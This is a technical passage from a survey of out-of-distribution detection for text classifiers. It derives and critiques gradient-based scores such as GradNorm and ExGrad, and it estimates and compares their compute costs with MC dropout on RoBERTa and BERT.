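Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018), in *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*, treat the predicted class $c$ as if it were correct. The loss is then $-\log p_c$, and the score is the norm of its gradient with respect to the weights. The norm measures the gradient's overall size, either as the sum of the absolute values of its entries (L1) or as the square root of the sum of their squares (L2). The less confident the classifier is, the further $p_c$ is from 1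 and the more the weights would have to change, which Oberdiek and colleagues call "re-learning-stress". A large norm therefore suggests an OOD input.

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, use a uniform target, which gives each of the $C$ classes a probability of $1/C$. The loss in their score, GradNorm, is the KL divergence between this target $u$ and the softmax output:

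$$\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p) = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\log p_k - \log C$$

The last term is constant, so the gradient is the average of the gradients for all $C$ possible labels. Huang and colleagues expect the model's prediction for an ID input to be confident, and so far from uniform, which makes the gradient large. They expect more even probabilities for an OOD input, which make the gradient smaller, so a small norm suggests that the input is OOD.

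With either target, the slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the class's probability minus its target value. For the recipe, the predicted class gives the same small slopes as the label "politics" did (−0.064, 0.047 and 0.017), while the uniform target gives large ones (0.603, −0.287 and −0.316). Both results make the recipe look like an ID text, so neither target corrects the model's confident mistake.

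| | Predicted-class score | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 for the predicted class, 0 for the rest | $1/C$ for every class |
| Slope at the predicted class's logit | $p_c - 1$ | $p_c - 1/C$ |
| Slope at any other logit | $p_k$ | $p_k - 1/C$ |
| Points to OOD when | large | small |

Using the wrong sign reverses the detector's ranking, so an AUROC of 86% becomes 14% and the detector flags the most typical ID texts first. This mistake is easy to make when combining code from papers with different sign conventions. An AUROC below 50% suggests that the sign is wrong but doesn't prove it, since a score with the right sign can also do worse than chance on some shifts. Researchers should determine the sign from the score's definition before they look at the test results.

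A less common target marks every class as correct at once. Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, combine this target with binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. They expect larger gradients for OOD inputs, because the network would have to learn new features for the input as well as the unusual label. They train a small detector on the squared L2 gradient norms for each set of parameters, rather than using the norm directly as a score. The detector is trained on examples from both the ID and the OOD dataset, which makes the method open-box. Its AUROC of 99.8% with small photographs as ID data and house numbers as OOD data is therefore not comparable with results for scores developed without OOD examples.

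### Deriving the last-layer score

Huang and colleagues obtained their best results from the gradient for the last layer alone, and for that layer the score has a simple formula. As in training, the slope for the weight $W_{ki}$ is the slope at logit $k$ times the feature $h_i$:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial W_{ki}} = \left(p_k - \frac{1}{C}\right)h_i$$

The gradient is therefore a grid with one row per class and one column per feature, and every entry is a product. Adding up the absolute values separates the two factors:

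$$\sum_{k}\sum_{i}\left|p_k - \frac{1}{C}\right||h_i| = \frac{1}{C}\,U\,V, \qquad U = \sum_i |h_i|, \qquad V = \sum_{k}\left|1 - C\,p_k\right|$$

With a softmax temperature of 1, $U$ is the L1 norm of the feature vector, and $V$ measures how far the probabilities are from uniform. Both come from the forward pass, so computing this version of GradNorm doesn't require a backward pass. Gradients from earlier layers do require one, and the amount of computation depends on the layer.

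The predicted-class score also splits into two factors at the last layer. Its L2 norm is

$$\sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}\;\times\;\sqrt{(1-p_c)^2 + \sum_{k\neq c}p_k^2}$$

Suppose a text has three features, $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$, and there are three classes. Then $U$ is 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5, and the L2 norm of $h$ is $\sqrt{5.25}$, or 2.291. If the probabilities are (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), $V$ is 1.7 + 0.85 + 0.85 = 3.4, so GradNorm is 3.5 × 3.4 / 3, or 3.97. The table compares this prediction with a less confident one for the same features.

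| | Probabilities (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | Probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| $V$ | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| GradNorm, $UV/3$ | 3.97 | 0.47 |
| Slopes with the predicted class as target | −0.1, 0.05, 0.05 | −0.6, 0.3, 0.3 |
| L2 norm of those slopes | 0.122 | 0.735 |
| Predicted-class L2 norm | 0.28 | 1.68 |

Under both scores, the less confident prediction is more likely to be OOD, because its GradNorm score is lower (0.47 versus 3.97) and its predicted-class score is higher (1.68 versus 0.28).

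These formulas don't cover every gradient score for text. The gradient of a fully connected layer that acts on a single vector is always made of products, but in earlier layers one factor is a signal passed back through the later weights. Inside a transformer, the same weights act on every word piece, so the gradient is a sum of products over all the pieces and its norm no longer splits into two factors. In their text experiments, Jelenić and colleagues take the L2 norm at the penultimate layer, with the predicted class as the target, so their score can't be calculated from $h$ and $p$ with the last-layer formula.

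### When GradNorm differs from MSP

The differences between the probabilities and $1/C$ add up to zero, so the classes above $1/C$ contribute exactly half of $V$. If only the predicted class is above $1/C$, doubling its contribution gives

$$V = 2\,(C \cdot \text{MSP} - 1), \qquad \text{GradNorm} = 2U\left(\text{MSP} - \frac{1}{C}\right)$$

For the probabilities (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), $V$ is 2 × (2.7 − 1) = 3.4, as before. This condition always holds with two classes, except in an exact tie, where $V$ and the formula are both zero. With more classes, it must hold if MSP is above $1 - 1/C$, because the other classes' probabilities then sum to less than $1/C$.

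Under this condition, $V$ ranks texts exactly as MSP does, so GradNorm can change the ranking only through $U$. Suppose one text has an MSP of 0.9 and a $U$ of 3.5, and another has an MSP of 0.8 and a $U$ of 6. With three classes, their GradNorm scores are 3.97 and 5.60, so the less confident text looks more like ID data under GradNorm. Such changes improve detection only if ID texts tend to have larger feature vectors than OOD texts.

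With the L1 norm, the predicted-class score is $2U(1 - \text{MSP})$. If the features double in size while the probabilities stay the same, both this score and GradNorm double. A higher GradNorm score indicates ID text, but a higher predicted-class score indicates OOD text, so at most one of them can benefit from feature size on a given dataset. On some text shifts, the feature norm makes GradNorm worse than MSP.

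With many classes, $V$ can also rank texts differently from MSP. If a dialogue system recognises 150 kinds of request and spreads its probability evenly over $m$ of them, $V/(2C)$ is $1 - m/150$.

| Number of classes sharing the probability | MSP | $V/(2C)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.987 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.933 |
| 150 | 0.007 | 0 |

MSP halves when the system splits its probability evenly between two requests, but $V$ hardly changes. This stability could be useful, because a tie between two known requests may only mean that the user's wording was ambiguous. But it could also cause $V$ to miss an OOD request that resembles two known ones.

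### Results on images

Early results for the predicted-class score were modest. Oberdiek and colleagues trained ten small networks on handwritten digits and tested how well several scores separated correctly classified digits from other images. With letters as the OOD inputs, the L2 norm had an AUROC of 87.3%, compared with 87.6% for MSP and 88.4% for entropy. The norm also had a lower AUROC than both on small grey photographs (98.3%, against 99.1% and 99.4%) and on random noise (91.1%, against 93.0% and 93.5%).

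Combining several measurements of the gradient in each layer with entropy worked better. A logistic regression on all of these, trained only to separate correct from incorrect digit predictions, raised the AUROC for letters to 89.3%. For the photographs it reached 99.2%, slightly below entropy alone. Gradients from the whole network may therefore add some information, but the gain over entropy was at most about one point.

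GradNorm's gains were much larger. Huang and colleagues used a ResNet, a common type of image network, trained on ImageNet. They tested it on four sets of OOD images: one of plants and animals, two of scenes, and one of textures, all from categories outside ImageNet. The table gives averages over the four sets.

| Score | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.96 | 79.29 |
| Energy | 71.03 | 82.74 |
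| GradNorm, all parameters | 69.35 | 81.14 |
| $U$ alone | 71.00 | 74.65 |
| $V$ alone | 73.18 | 81.66 |
| GradNorm, last layer | 54.70 | 86.31 |

The last-layer score accepted far fewer OOD images than the energy score did. Adding the gradients for the rest of the network removed almost all of this advantage. Neither $U$ nor $V$ alone did nearly as well, so the size of the features and the shape of the output complemented each other on these images.

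Replacing the uniform target with the predicted class made the results much worse, raising FPR95 by 48 points on one set of scenes. Huang and colleagues say the uniform target works better because it uses information from all the labels. Based on the formulas, another reason may be that ID images tended to have larger features, which help GradNorm but work against the predicted-class score.

The choice of norm mattered almost as much. Average FPR95 was 54.70% with the L1 norm but 76.83% with the L2 norm, which gives more weight to large entries. With the L∞ norm, which keeps only the largest entry, it was 83.56%. The norm applies to both factors, so changing it affects how both the features and the output are measured. For a prediction with an MSP above $2/C$, the L∞ score is the largest feature multiplied by the difference between the MSP and $1/C$. The best norm also varied between datasets.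 On textures, a norm with an exponent of 0.8 had an FPR95 of 33.40%, compared with 61.42% for L1.

Huang and colleagues also varied the temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax, and found that a value of 1 gave the best average performance. At a very low temperature, the predicted class gets nearly all the probability, so $V$ is almost the same for every input and only $U$ affects the ranking. This explains why the FPR95 at a temperature of 0.0625 was 70.95%, almost equal to the 71.00% for $U$ alone. At a very high temperature, $V$ approaches zero and becomes proportional to the spread of the logits around their mean, so the ranking settles on $U$ times that spread. Huang and colleagues attribute the decline in performance at high temperatures to $V$ approaching zero, but shrinking every score by the same factor would not affect the ranking.

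In a separate comparison, GradNorm's FPR95 worsened from 55.84% to 66.20% when the 101-layer ResNet was made three times as wide. The comparison doesn't include MSP or energy, so it is unclear whether GradNorm lost its advantage over them or whether the wider network made detection harder for every score.

The gains also depended on the metric and the dataset. With DenseNet, another type of image network, GradNorm's average FPR95 was 41.00%, compared with 51.29% for energy, but its AUROC was only slightly higher, at 88.07% compared with 87.30%. With CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as the ID data, GradNorm's average AUROC was 81.72%, compared with 78.01% for energy. On scenes, however, GradNorm's AUROC was only 65.99%, below energy's 72.98%.

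Huang and colleagues also compared GradNorm with Lee and AlRegib's method, training the detector on random noise instead of real OOD images. The detector's average FPR95 on the ImageNet test was 70.15%, much worse than GradNorm's. It did better than GradNorm on textures, at 43.39% against 61.42%, possibly because noise resembles textures more than it resembles scenes or animals.

### Whether the gradient contributes anything

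Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, argue that GradNorm's performance comes from combining feature size and output probabilities, both available without a gradient. They identify the output factor, scaled to $V/(2C)$, as the total variation distance between the prediction and the uniform distribution, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities.

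They first compared several gradient scores on three small image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes). Each dataset served in turn as the ID data, with the other two as OOD data. Comparing $V$ alone with GradNorm isolates the effect of multiplying by $U$.

| ID data | OOD data | AUROC of $V$ alone (%) | AUROC of GradNorm (%) |
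|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 97.4 | 89.6 |
| MNIST | SVHN | 99.0 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 92.8 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.8 | 99.5 |
| SVHN | MNIST | 81.1 | 73.5 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 95.5 | 92.6 |
| Average | | 93.5 | 90.6 |

Feature size helped in only one of the six cases. The output factor alone also had a higher average than any of the seven gradient scores tested. Its average was only slightly above MSP's 93.2%, so these tests do not show that total variation distance is a better choice than MSP.

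On ImageNet, feature size did help. Total variation distance alone averaged 81.6%, and multiplying it by $U$ to get GradNorm raised the average to 86.4%. But Igoe and colleagues got a higher average, 87.9%, by multiplying $U$ by the negative energy. This product uses no gradient, and it beat GradNorm on all four OOD sets. A different norm for the features raised the average to 91.7%, although Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that they chose it using the test data.

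Multiplying by energy has a drawback that they do not discuss. Energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which training does not determine, and changing that level can reverse the product's ranking of two inputs. For example, if two inputs have feature norms of 10 and 12 and negative energies of 5 and 4, the products are 50 and 48. If every logit is 10 higher, the products are 150 and 168, so the order switches. The balance between the two factors may therefore differ from one trained network to another. GradNorm avoids this problem because $V$ depends only on the probabilities.

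Igoe and colleagues also tested a score of their own, ExGrad, which takes the gradient norm for each possible label and averages these norms using the predicted probabilities. At the last layer it equals

$$2U\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$$

ExGrad did better than GradNorm on the small datasets, averaging 92.5%, but reached only 69.4% on ImageNet. Igoe and colleagues found the reason for this poor result unclear. One likely cause is that confident ID images make the sum small while their larger features make $U$ large, so the two factors push the score in opposite directions. This can't be the whole explanation, because reversing the output factor and multiplying it by $U$ still gave only 74.8%.

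### The feature-extraction hypothesis

Igoe and colleagues also critique the intuition behind Lee and AlRegib's work, which they call the feature-extraction hypothesis. It holds that most of a deep network extracts features, so if a trained network would have to change a lot to learn an input, its existing features must be unsuitable and the input is probably unfamiliar. They point out that GradNorm rests on the opposite intuition, even though they describe it as using the same loss. However, the losses differ. Lee and AlRegib use binary cross-entropy with a target of "yes" for every class, while GradNorm uses a softmax with a target split evenly across classes. The norm could therefore be higher for unfamiliar inputs under one loss and lower under the other, and both groups could be right.

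Their main objection is that a network can fit a single input to a uniform target without learning new features, because it only has to change its output at that one point. They therefore designed a score whose loss also includes one training example from each class, so that a good fit requires a useful mapping from images to classes. They reasoned that if gradients revealed missing features, this score should work better with the gradients of the whole network than with those of the last layer. Instead, average AUROC was 78.7% for the whole network and 92.5% for the last layer.

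This experiment is weaker than the averages suggest. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the whole-network version scored 50.5% and 50.2%, which is about chance. On the other four pairs, the two versions averaged 92.9% and 92.8%, so the gap comes entirely from the CIFAR-10 network. Perhaps the added training examples dominated the gradient there, since they are the same for every test input and contain no information about that input.

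The ordinary gradient scores provide better evidence. In the tests on small images, GradNorm averaged 90.6% with the last layer and 89.2% with the whole network, while ExGrad averaged 92.5% and 92.6% respectively. The last layer had a much larger advantage in Huang and colleagues' ImageNet results. If the earlier layers' gradients revealed missing features, including them would probably help more than this.

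The last-layer score is a function of $h$ and $p$, so it can't contain any information beyond what they contain. This argument doesn't rule out useful information in other gradients, whose norms depend on weights and activations throughout the network. Igoe and colleagues accept that gradients might contain such information, but argue that the methods they examined got nothing from gradients that couldn't be obtained more easily.

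### Later methods that use more than the norm

*Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) still defends the idea that OOD inputs require larger updates. It compares the squared L2 norms of gradients and activations layer by layer and finds a sharper separation in the gradients. This doesn't answer the critique by Igoe and colleagues, who claim that features combined with the output are sufficient, because it compares gradients with activations alone.

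Other work has moved from the gradient's size to its direction. *GROOD* (2023) gives each class a prototype, which is a typical feature vector, and adds one more prototype for OOD inputs. A softmax over the distances between the input's features and the prototypes gives a probability for each prototype. The norm of the gradient equals the probability of the OOD prototype, so the norm is again just an output of the model. The direction adds information about where the input's features lie relative to that prototype, so *GROOD* measures distances between whole gradients.

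*Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) uses gradients to change the features before computing a score. The method takes the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to the features, sets the 5% of features with the largest gradients to zero, estimates the new logits and computes the energy from them. The idea is that high confidence on an OOD input often comes from a few features, whereas the evidence for an ID input is spread more widely. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the method's average FPR95 was 23.2%, compared with 68.5% for ordinary energy and 80.1% for MSP.

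That is a large gain, but it may not come from the gradient. If the features feed directly into a linear last layer, then $z_c = \sum_i W_{ci}h_i$, and the gradient of $z_c$ with respect to $h$ is row $c$ of $W$, which is the same for every input with predicted class $c$. The method would then remove a fixed list of features for each class, which could be determined in advance from the weights. The feature values would still differ between inputs, so removing them could be useful, but the gradient would add no information specific to the input.

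In the ImageNet comparisons for the method, MSP, ODIN, energy and ReAct each have the same results on MobileNetV2 as on ResNet-50, to two decimal places, so at least one set of baselines is probably wrong. The main comparisons also omit GradNorm, so they can't show whether removing features works better than measuring the size of the gradient.

Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, remove the size of the gradient from the score altogether. They start from the observation that, in a well-trained classifier, inputs of the same class tend to have similar gradients. They compute the average gradient for each class and use principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation, to describe the space these averages span. For a new input, they subtract the overall average gradient and measure

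$$s = \frac{\|\text{part of the gradient inside that space}\|}{\|\text{whole gradient}\|}$$

A value near 1 suggests an ID input. The score $s$ depends on the direction of the centred gradient, not its length. Unlike GradNorm, the method needs training data to compute the averages, so it is open-box. It also takes the gradient of the largest logit instead of a loss. For the last layer, that gradient is the feature vector $h$ placed in the predicted class's row, so a last-layer version would compare features with class averages and again need no backward pass. Gradients from other layers could contain more information, and Seleznova and colleagues found that the best choice of parameters varied between models.

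Their experiments also give a reason to doubt that the image results apply to text. They compared networks pretrained on a large general dataset with networks trained only on the ID data, in pairs matched for ID accuracy. Confidence-based scores often got worse with pretrained features, while methods that compared inputs with the geometry of the ID data improved. Huang and colleagues' main ImageNet network had no broader pretraining, whereas text encoders such as BERT are pretrained before fine-tuning. If the same pattern holds for text, GradNorm's confidence factor may be less useful there than on ImageNet.

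## What the scores cost to compute

Every score needs at least one forward pass, so the forward pass is a convenient unit of compute. MSP, entropy and energy need exactly one. MC dropout needs $T$, or $T+1$ if the label comes from an ordinary pass with dropout off. A gradient through the whole network takes about as much compute as three forward passes, because the backward pass takes roughly as much as two.

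That factor of two comes from the matrix multiplications, which make up most of the computation. In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its weight matrix $M$ by its input $a$. In the backward pass, it uses the slopes $\delta$ at its output to compute $M^\top\delta$, the slopes for the layer below, and $\delta a^\top$, the gradient for $M$. Each of these multiplications is the same size as the one in the forward pass.

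### An estimate for RoBERTa-base

Each of the 12 layers in RoBERTa-base has four 768 × 768 weight matrices for attention, the step that mixes information between word pieces, and two 768 × 3,072 matrices. That makes 7.1 million weights per layer and 85 million in total, leaving out the embedding table, which the model only looks things up in. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per word piece. For a text of 128 pieces, a forward pass therefore takes

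$$2 \times 85\text{ million} \times 128 \approx 22\text{ billion operations}$$

| Score | Forward passes | Operations (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, entropy or energy | 1 | 22 |
| GradNorm, last layer | 1 | 22 |
| Gradient norm, whole network | 3 | 65 |
| MC dropout, 10 passes | 10 | 217 |
| MC dropout, 30 passes | 30 | 652 |
| MC dropout, 30 passes, with a separate pass for the label | 31 | 674 |

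These figures are estimated rather than measured, on the assumption that dropout is active throughout the encoder, so every pass must be computed from scratch. They exclude attention's comparisons between word pieces, which add about 3% at this length and about 11% at 512 pieces. Longer texts raise every figure in the table but hardly change the ratios.

### The cost of a gradient depends on the layer

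Last-layer GradNorm adds almost no computation to the forward pass. For a classifier with 150 classes, computing its two factors, $U$ and $V$, takes roughly 2,000 operations, about a ten-millionth of the number in the forward pass. Software that builds the whole last-layer gradient computes 115,200 products, which is still trivial. These estimates are consistent with Huang and colleagues' description of the added computation as negligible. Gradient scores require substantial extra computation only when they use gradients from deeper in the network.

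The amount of computation also depends on how far down the backward pass goes, because it can stop at the lowest layer whose gradient the score uses. Computing the gradient for only the top transformer layer adds about two twelfths of a forward pass, for a total of 1.17 passes, or 25 billion operations. Using the top six layers brings the total to two passes. Using only the bottom layer also takes about two, because the backward pass must go through the whole network, though it can skip the other layers' weight gradients.

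Computing gradients for all layers, as Lee and AlRegib do, takes about three times as many operations as a forward pass alone. This ratio holds for larger models because the forward and backward passes grow together. Huang and colleagues warn that using all layers can become intractable as models grow, but that overstates the problem in terms of operations, and memory is more likely to be the obstacle.

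The amount of computation also depends on the choice of target. GradNorm needs only one backward pass for all the classes, because the average of their gradients is the gradient of their average loss. Igoe and colleagues' ExGrad averages the norms instead, so it needs a separate backward pass for each class. With 150 classes and gradients for the whole network, it would take about as much computation as 301 forward passes, ten times as much as 30 dropout passes.

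### Costs that operation counts miss

During ordinary prediction, the software can discard a layer's intermediate values once the next layer has used them. A backward pass uses them again, so they have to stay in memory. For RoBERTa-base, that means storing roughly 14,000 numbers per word piece in each layer. In 32-bit precision, a text of 128 pieces takes about 85 megabytes across all layers, and a batch of 32 such texts takes 2.7 gigabytes. MC dropout doesn't require this storage because it uses only forward passes.

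Gradient scores are also harder to compute in batches. Training software normally adds up the gradients of all the texts in a batch, but a detector needs the norm of each text's gradient, which can't be recovered from the sum. For example, the gradients (3, 0) and (−3, 0) each have norm 3, but their sum is zero. Processing one text at a time avoids the problem but leaves much of a GPU idle. Keeping 32 full gradients separate takes about 11 gigabytes of memory, though software can reduce this by computing the norm of each layer's gradient and then discarding the gradient.

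With the L2 norm there is a shortcut. If a weight matrix has the gradient $G = \sum_t \delta_t a_t^\top$, summed over word pieces, its squared norm is

$$\|G\|_2^2 = \sum_{t}\sum_{s}(a_t\cdot a_s)(\delta_t\cdot\delta_s)$$

This formula uses only dot products between word pieces, so there is no need to build $G$. For a 768 × 768 matrix and 128 pieces, it takes about a third of the operations that building $G$ would. The L1 norm, which worked best for GradNorm on images, has no such formula, so computing a deep L1 score requires building every gradient.

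The software that serves a model can rule out either type of score. Many serving systems support only forward passes, and some round the weights to 8-bit integers, which makes gradients harder to compute. A deep gradient score may therefore require a second copy of the model in its original training software. Deployment tools commonly remove dropout layers, so MC dropout may need a special export that keeps them. Last-layer GradNorm only requires the server to return the feature vector along with the probabilities.

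Operation counts are also a poor guide to how long a user waits. The 30 dropout passes are independent, so a GPU with spare capacity can run them together as a batch of 30 copies of the text, each with its own masks, and this may not take much longer than a single pass. A backward pass can't start until the forward pass has finished. On a lightly used server, the MC dropout score could therefore take less time to compute than a full gradient score, despite needing ten times the operations.

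A server that can classify 1,000 texts a second at full load can handle about 330 with a full gradient score and about 33 with 30 dropout passes. The publisher might not notice the slowdown when sorting a few hundred stories a day, but a service that filters millions of comments would need many more machines.

### Measured times for BERT

In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), Liu, Lin and colleagues timed several methods on CLINC, a dataset of requests to a dialogue system. They fine-tuned BERT-base on 150 kinds of request and used 1,500 requests outside these as OOD inputs. They computed the MC dropout score from ten passes and built the ensemble from ten separately trained models. An extended version, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), gives the detection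 results. AUPR in the table is the area under the precision–recall curve. Unlike AUROC, it depends on how common OOD inputs are.

| Method | Time per text (ms) | AUROC (%) | AUPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 10.42 | 89.7 | 75.7 |
| MC dropout, 10 passes | 85.62 | 93.8 | 79.9 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 84.46 | 96.4 | 86.2 |
| SNGP | 17.36 | 96.9 | 88.0 |

Ten dropout passes took 8.2 times as long as one ordinary pass, close to the ratio expected from the operation count. On two image datasets, the ratios were 6.9 and 9.0. MC dropout improved AUROC by 4.1 points on CLINC, but its classification accuracy was 96.1%, compared with 96.5% for ordinary BERT. This small loss is a reason to take the label from an ordinary pass, even though this adds a pass.

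The last row is SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), which Liu, Lin and colleagues designed to avoid repeated passes. During training, it limits how far weight matrices can stretch their inputs, which is meant to keep distances between feature vectors meaningful. It also replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows as a text's features move away from those of the training texts. SNGP detected more OOD requests than MC dropout in a fifth of the time, but it requires training the classifier differently, so it can't be used on one that is already trained.

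Liu, Lin and colleagues say that SNGP keeps the latency of a single ordinary network, yet it took 67% longer than ordinary BERT here. A version with only the limit on the weights also took 17.36 milliseconds, which seems odd because that limit applies during training and should not slow prediction. The extra seven milliseconds may therefore come from the implementation, and small differences in these timings deserve little weight.

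Newer measurements suggest the absolute delay can be modest. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026), a RoBERTa classifier running locally took 2.4 milliseconds per request, while a large language model reached over the internet took a median of 981 milliseconds. At the RoBERTa speed, 30 dropout passes run one after another would take about 72 milliseconds, and a full gradient would take about 7. Both are well under the paper's 500-millisecond limit for conversation, so for an application with light traffic, the extra computation may not be a strong argument against either score.

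### Dropout in the top layers only

The largest saving for MC dropout comes from leaving dropout off in the lower layers, so that the software can compute their output once and reuse it. With dropout active in the top $k$ of 12 layers, the cost in forward passes is

$$\frac{12-k}{12} + T\,\frac{k}{12}$$

Thirty passes through the top two layers take as much computation as 5.8 forward passes. Thirty through the top layer alone take as much as 3.4, slightly more than a full gradient. If dropout acts only on the feature vector just before the output layer, the only repeated work is thirty multiplications by $W$, which for 150 classes take about 7 million operations, or 0.03% of a forward pass.

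Holm, Wright and Augenstein (2022) tested a version of this shortcut on five datasets in *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification*. They computed an intermediate representation of each text once, then ran it 50 times through the final dropout layer and the layers after it. They report that softmax was about ten times faster, but the speedup varies widely across their timings for whole test sets.

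| Test set | Softmax (seconds) | 50 dropout passes (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.0037 | 1.0076 | 272 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.0130 | 1.0876 | 84 |
| Wikipedia citations | 0.0149 | 1.1149 | 75 |
| IMDb | 0.0387 | 1.3860 | 36 |
| Amazon | 0.4067 | 4.9126 | 12 |

Fifty passes shouldn't take 272 times as long as one. Four of the dropout times are only a little over a second, although the test sets range from under a thousand to about ten thousand texts, so each time probably includes about a second of start-up. Subtracting one second from every dropout time leaves ratios between 2 and 10.

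The timings also seem to leave out the BERT encoder that produces the inputs for one of the two networks tested. By the estimate above, running an encoder of this size on the about 4,000 articles in the 20 Newsgroups test set would take at least 87 trillion operations, hundreds of times more than the GPU could do in 0.013 seconds. In a complete system, the encoder would account for most of the time, and this kind of MC dropout would add little because the tenfold increase applies only to the small network after the encoder.

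Computing the summary statistic can also be slow. Averaging the passes took less than 2 milliseconds on every dataset, but computing the entropy of their class votes took 216 seconds for the 10,000 IMDb reviews. Counting 500,000 votes shouldn't take that long, so the delay almost certainly comes from the code.

To compare quality, Holm and colleagues removed the most uncertain texts and measured how well the model classified the rest. With BERT inputs on 20 Newsgroups, removing 40% of the articles raised the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, from 0.858 to 0.974 with softmax. It reached 0.970 with the entropy of the votes and 0.949 with the average of the passes. The gap between confidence and accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between softmax and MC dropout on every dataset.

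When Holm and colleagues added random noise to the BERT embeddings of the test articles, however, softmax became far more overconfident than MC dropout. This is their closest test to OOD inputs, but it shows only that the softmax probabilities were too high, which doesn't necessarily affect how they rank texts. Holm and colleagues recommend softmax where the model is accurate and computing power is limited. They acknowledge that dropout throughout the network might do better than their version, which takes less compute.

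### What the shortcut loses

There is evidence that, at least for finding a classifier's mistakes, standard MC dropout beats softmax only when every dropout layer is active. Shelmanov, Tsymbalov and colleagues (2021) reported this in *How Certain is Your Transformer?*, and Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022) cite it in *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*. Shelmanov and colleagues also proposed making last-layer dropout more useful by choosing sets of units that behave differently from one another, instead of dropping units independently.

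They use a determinantal point process, which selects a set of units with probability proportional to the determinant of the units' correlation matrix. For two units with correlation $\rho$, the determinant is $1-\rho^2$. This is 0.19 when $\rho$ is 0.9 and 0.99 when $\rho$ is 0.1, so the process is about five times as likely to pick the less similar pair. Vazhentsev and colleagues put the added computation at under 0.5% of what standard MC dropout adds, which for 20 passes is less than a tenth of one forward pass.

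They extended the method by also choosing masks that differ from one another, and compared it with standard MC dropout on three text datasets. The table gives the area under the risk–coverage curve, which adds up the classifier's errors as the classifier accepts less certain texts, so lower is better. Both dropout methods use the MSP of the mean. The Mahalanobis score is the distance from a text's features to the nearest class average, adjusted for how the training features spread. This version limits the weights as SNGP does.

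| Score | MRPC | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, one pass | 22.32 | 17.93 | 49.48 |
| MC dropout, all layers, 20 passes | 14.38 | 14.00 | 42.95 |
| Diverse masks, last layer only | 21.79 | 17.55 | 47.86 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 13.44 | 11.77 | 40.07 |

The version of MC dropout that uses less compute kept only a small part of the full method's benefit. Vazhentsev and colleagues describe its advantage over softmax on SST-2 and CoLA as notable, but the differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. The Mahalanobis score takes only about one forward pass and did at least as well as full MC dropout, although it requires the training data and, in this version, a change to the training.

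These datasets test whether a score finds wrong answers on ID texts, so the ranking could differ for OOD detection. Even so, published gains for full MC dropout may not carry over to the version that needs less compute.

### Fewer passes and distillation

Using fewer passes reduces computation proportionally. Holm and colleagues chose 50 passes after measuring F1 on 20 Newsgroups with different numbers of passes. One dropout pass gave 0.821, ten gave 0.862, fifty gave 0.859 and a thousand gave 0.857. Ten passes were therefore enough for good labels, with a fifth of the computation needed for fifty. But F1 measures the quality of the averaged label, not of the uncertainty, and estimates of mutual information still improve after ten passes. A better test for a detector is to compare its AUROC at 10 and 30 passes on held-out data.

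A classifier can also run MC dropout on only some of the texts. If MSP is enough to decide four fifths of them and the rest get 30 dropout passes, the average is 1 + 0.2 × 30 = 7 forward passes per text. This method misses OOD texts with a high MSP, such as the recipe classified as politics with an MSP of 0.94, because they never get the dropout passes.

Distillation moves computation from prediction to training. A team runs all the dropout passes once on a large set of texts, then trains a second model, the student, to reproduce the result in a single pass. The student has to learn mutual information or another measure of disagreement between passes, as well as the averaged probabilities. Suppose the team uses 100,000 texts, 30 dropout passes on each and three rounds of training for the student. That takes as much computation as about 3.9 million forward passes. Each later prediction saves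 29 passes, so the team recovers the initial computation after roughly 134,000 texts.

The saving comes with a risk specific to OOD detection. A student trained only on ID texts sees few examples of the disagreement it is supposed to predict, so it may not match the original model on unfamiliar texts. Adding varied unlabelled texts to its training set should help, but the student still needs its own test on OOD data.

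## Measured gains over softmax on text benchmarks

Jelenić and colleagues tested MC dropout and a gradient norm on the same trained classifiers, so both can be compared directly with softmax scores. On average, 30 dropout passes raised AUROC by little more than one point over MSP, and the gradient norm hardly changed it. GradNorm improved more on MSP in a benchmark by Baran and colleagues, but the energy score beat GradNorm on all twelve test sets compared below. Both sets of results date from 2023 and come from encoders released in 2019 and 2020.

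### Two scores on eight datasets

Jelenić and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and ELECTRA, two encoders with the same number of layers but different pretraining tasks, on eight text collections. They took OOD sentences from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a large and varied corpus, and used as many of them as there were ID test texts. They trained each classifier with five random seeds and averaged the results. Their MC dropout score was the entropy of the mean prediction over 30 passes, and their gradient score was the gradient norm for the predicted class at the penultimate layer.

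The table gives differences in AUROC, in percentage points. In each cell, the first number is for RoBERTa and the second for ELECTRA.

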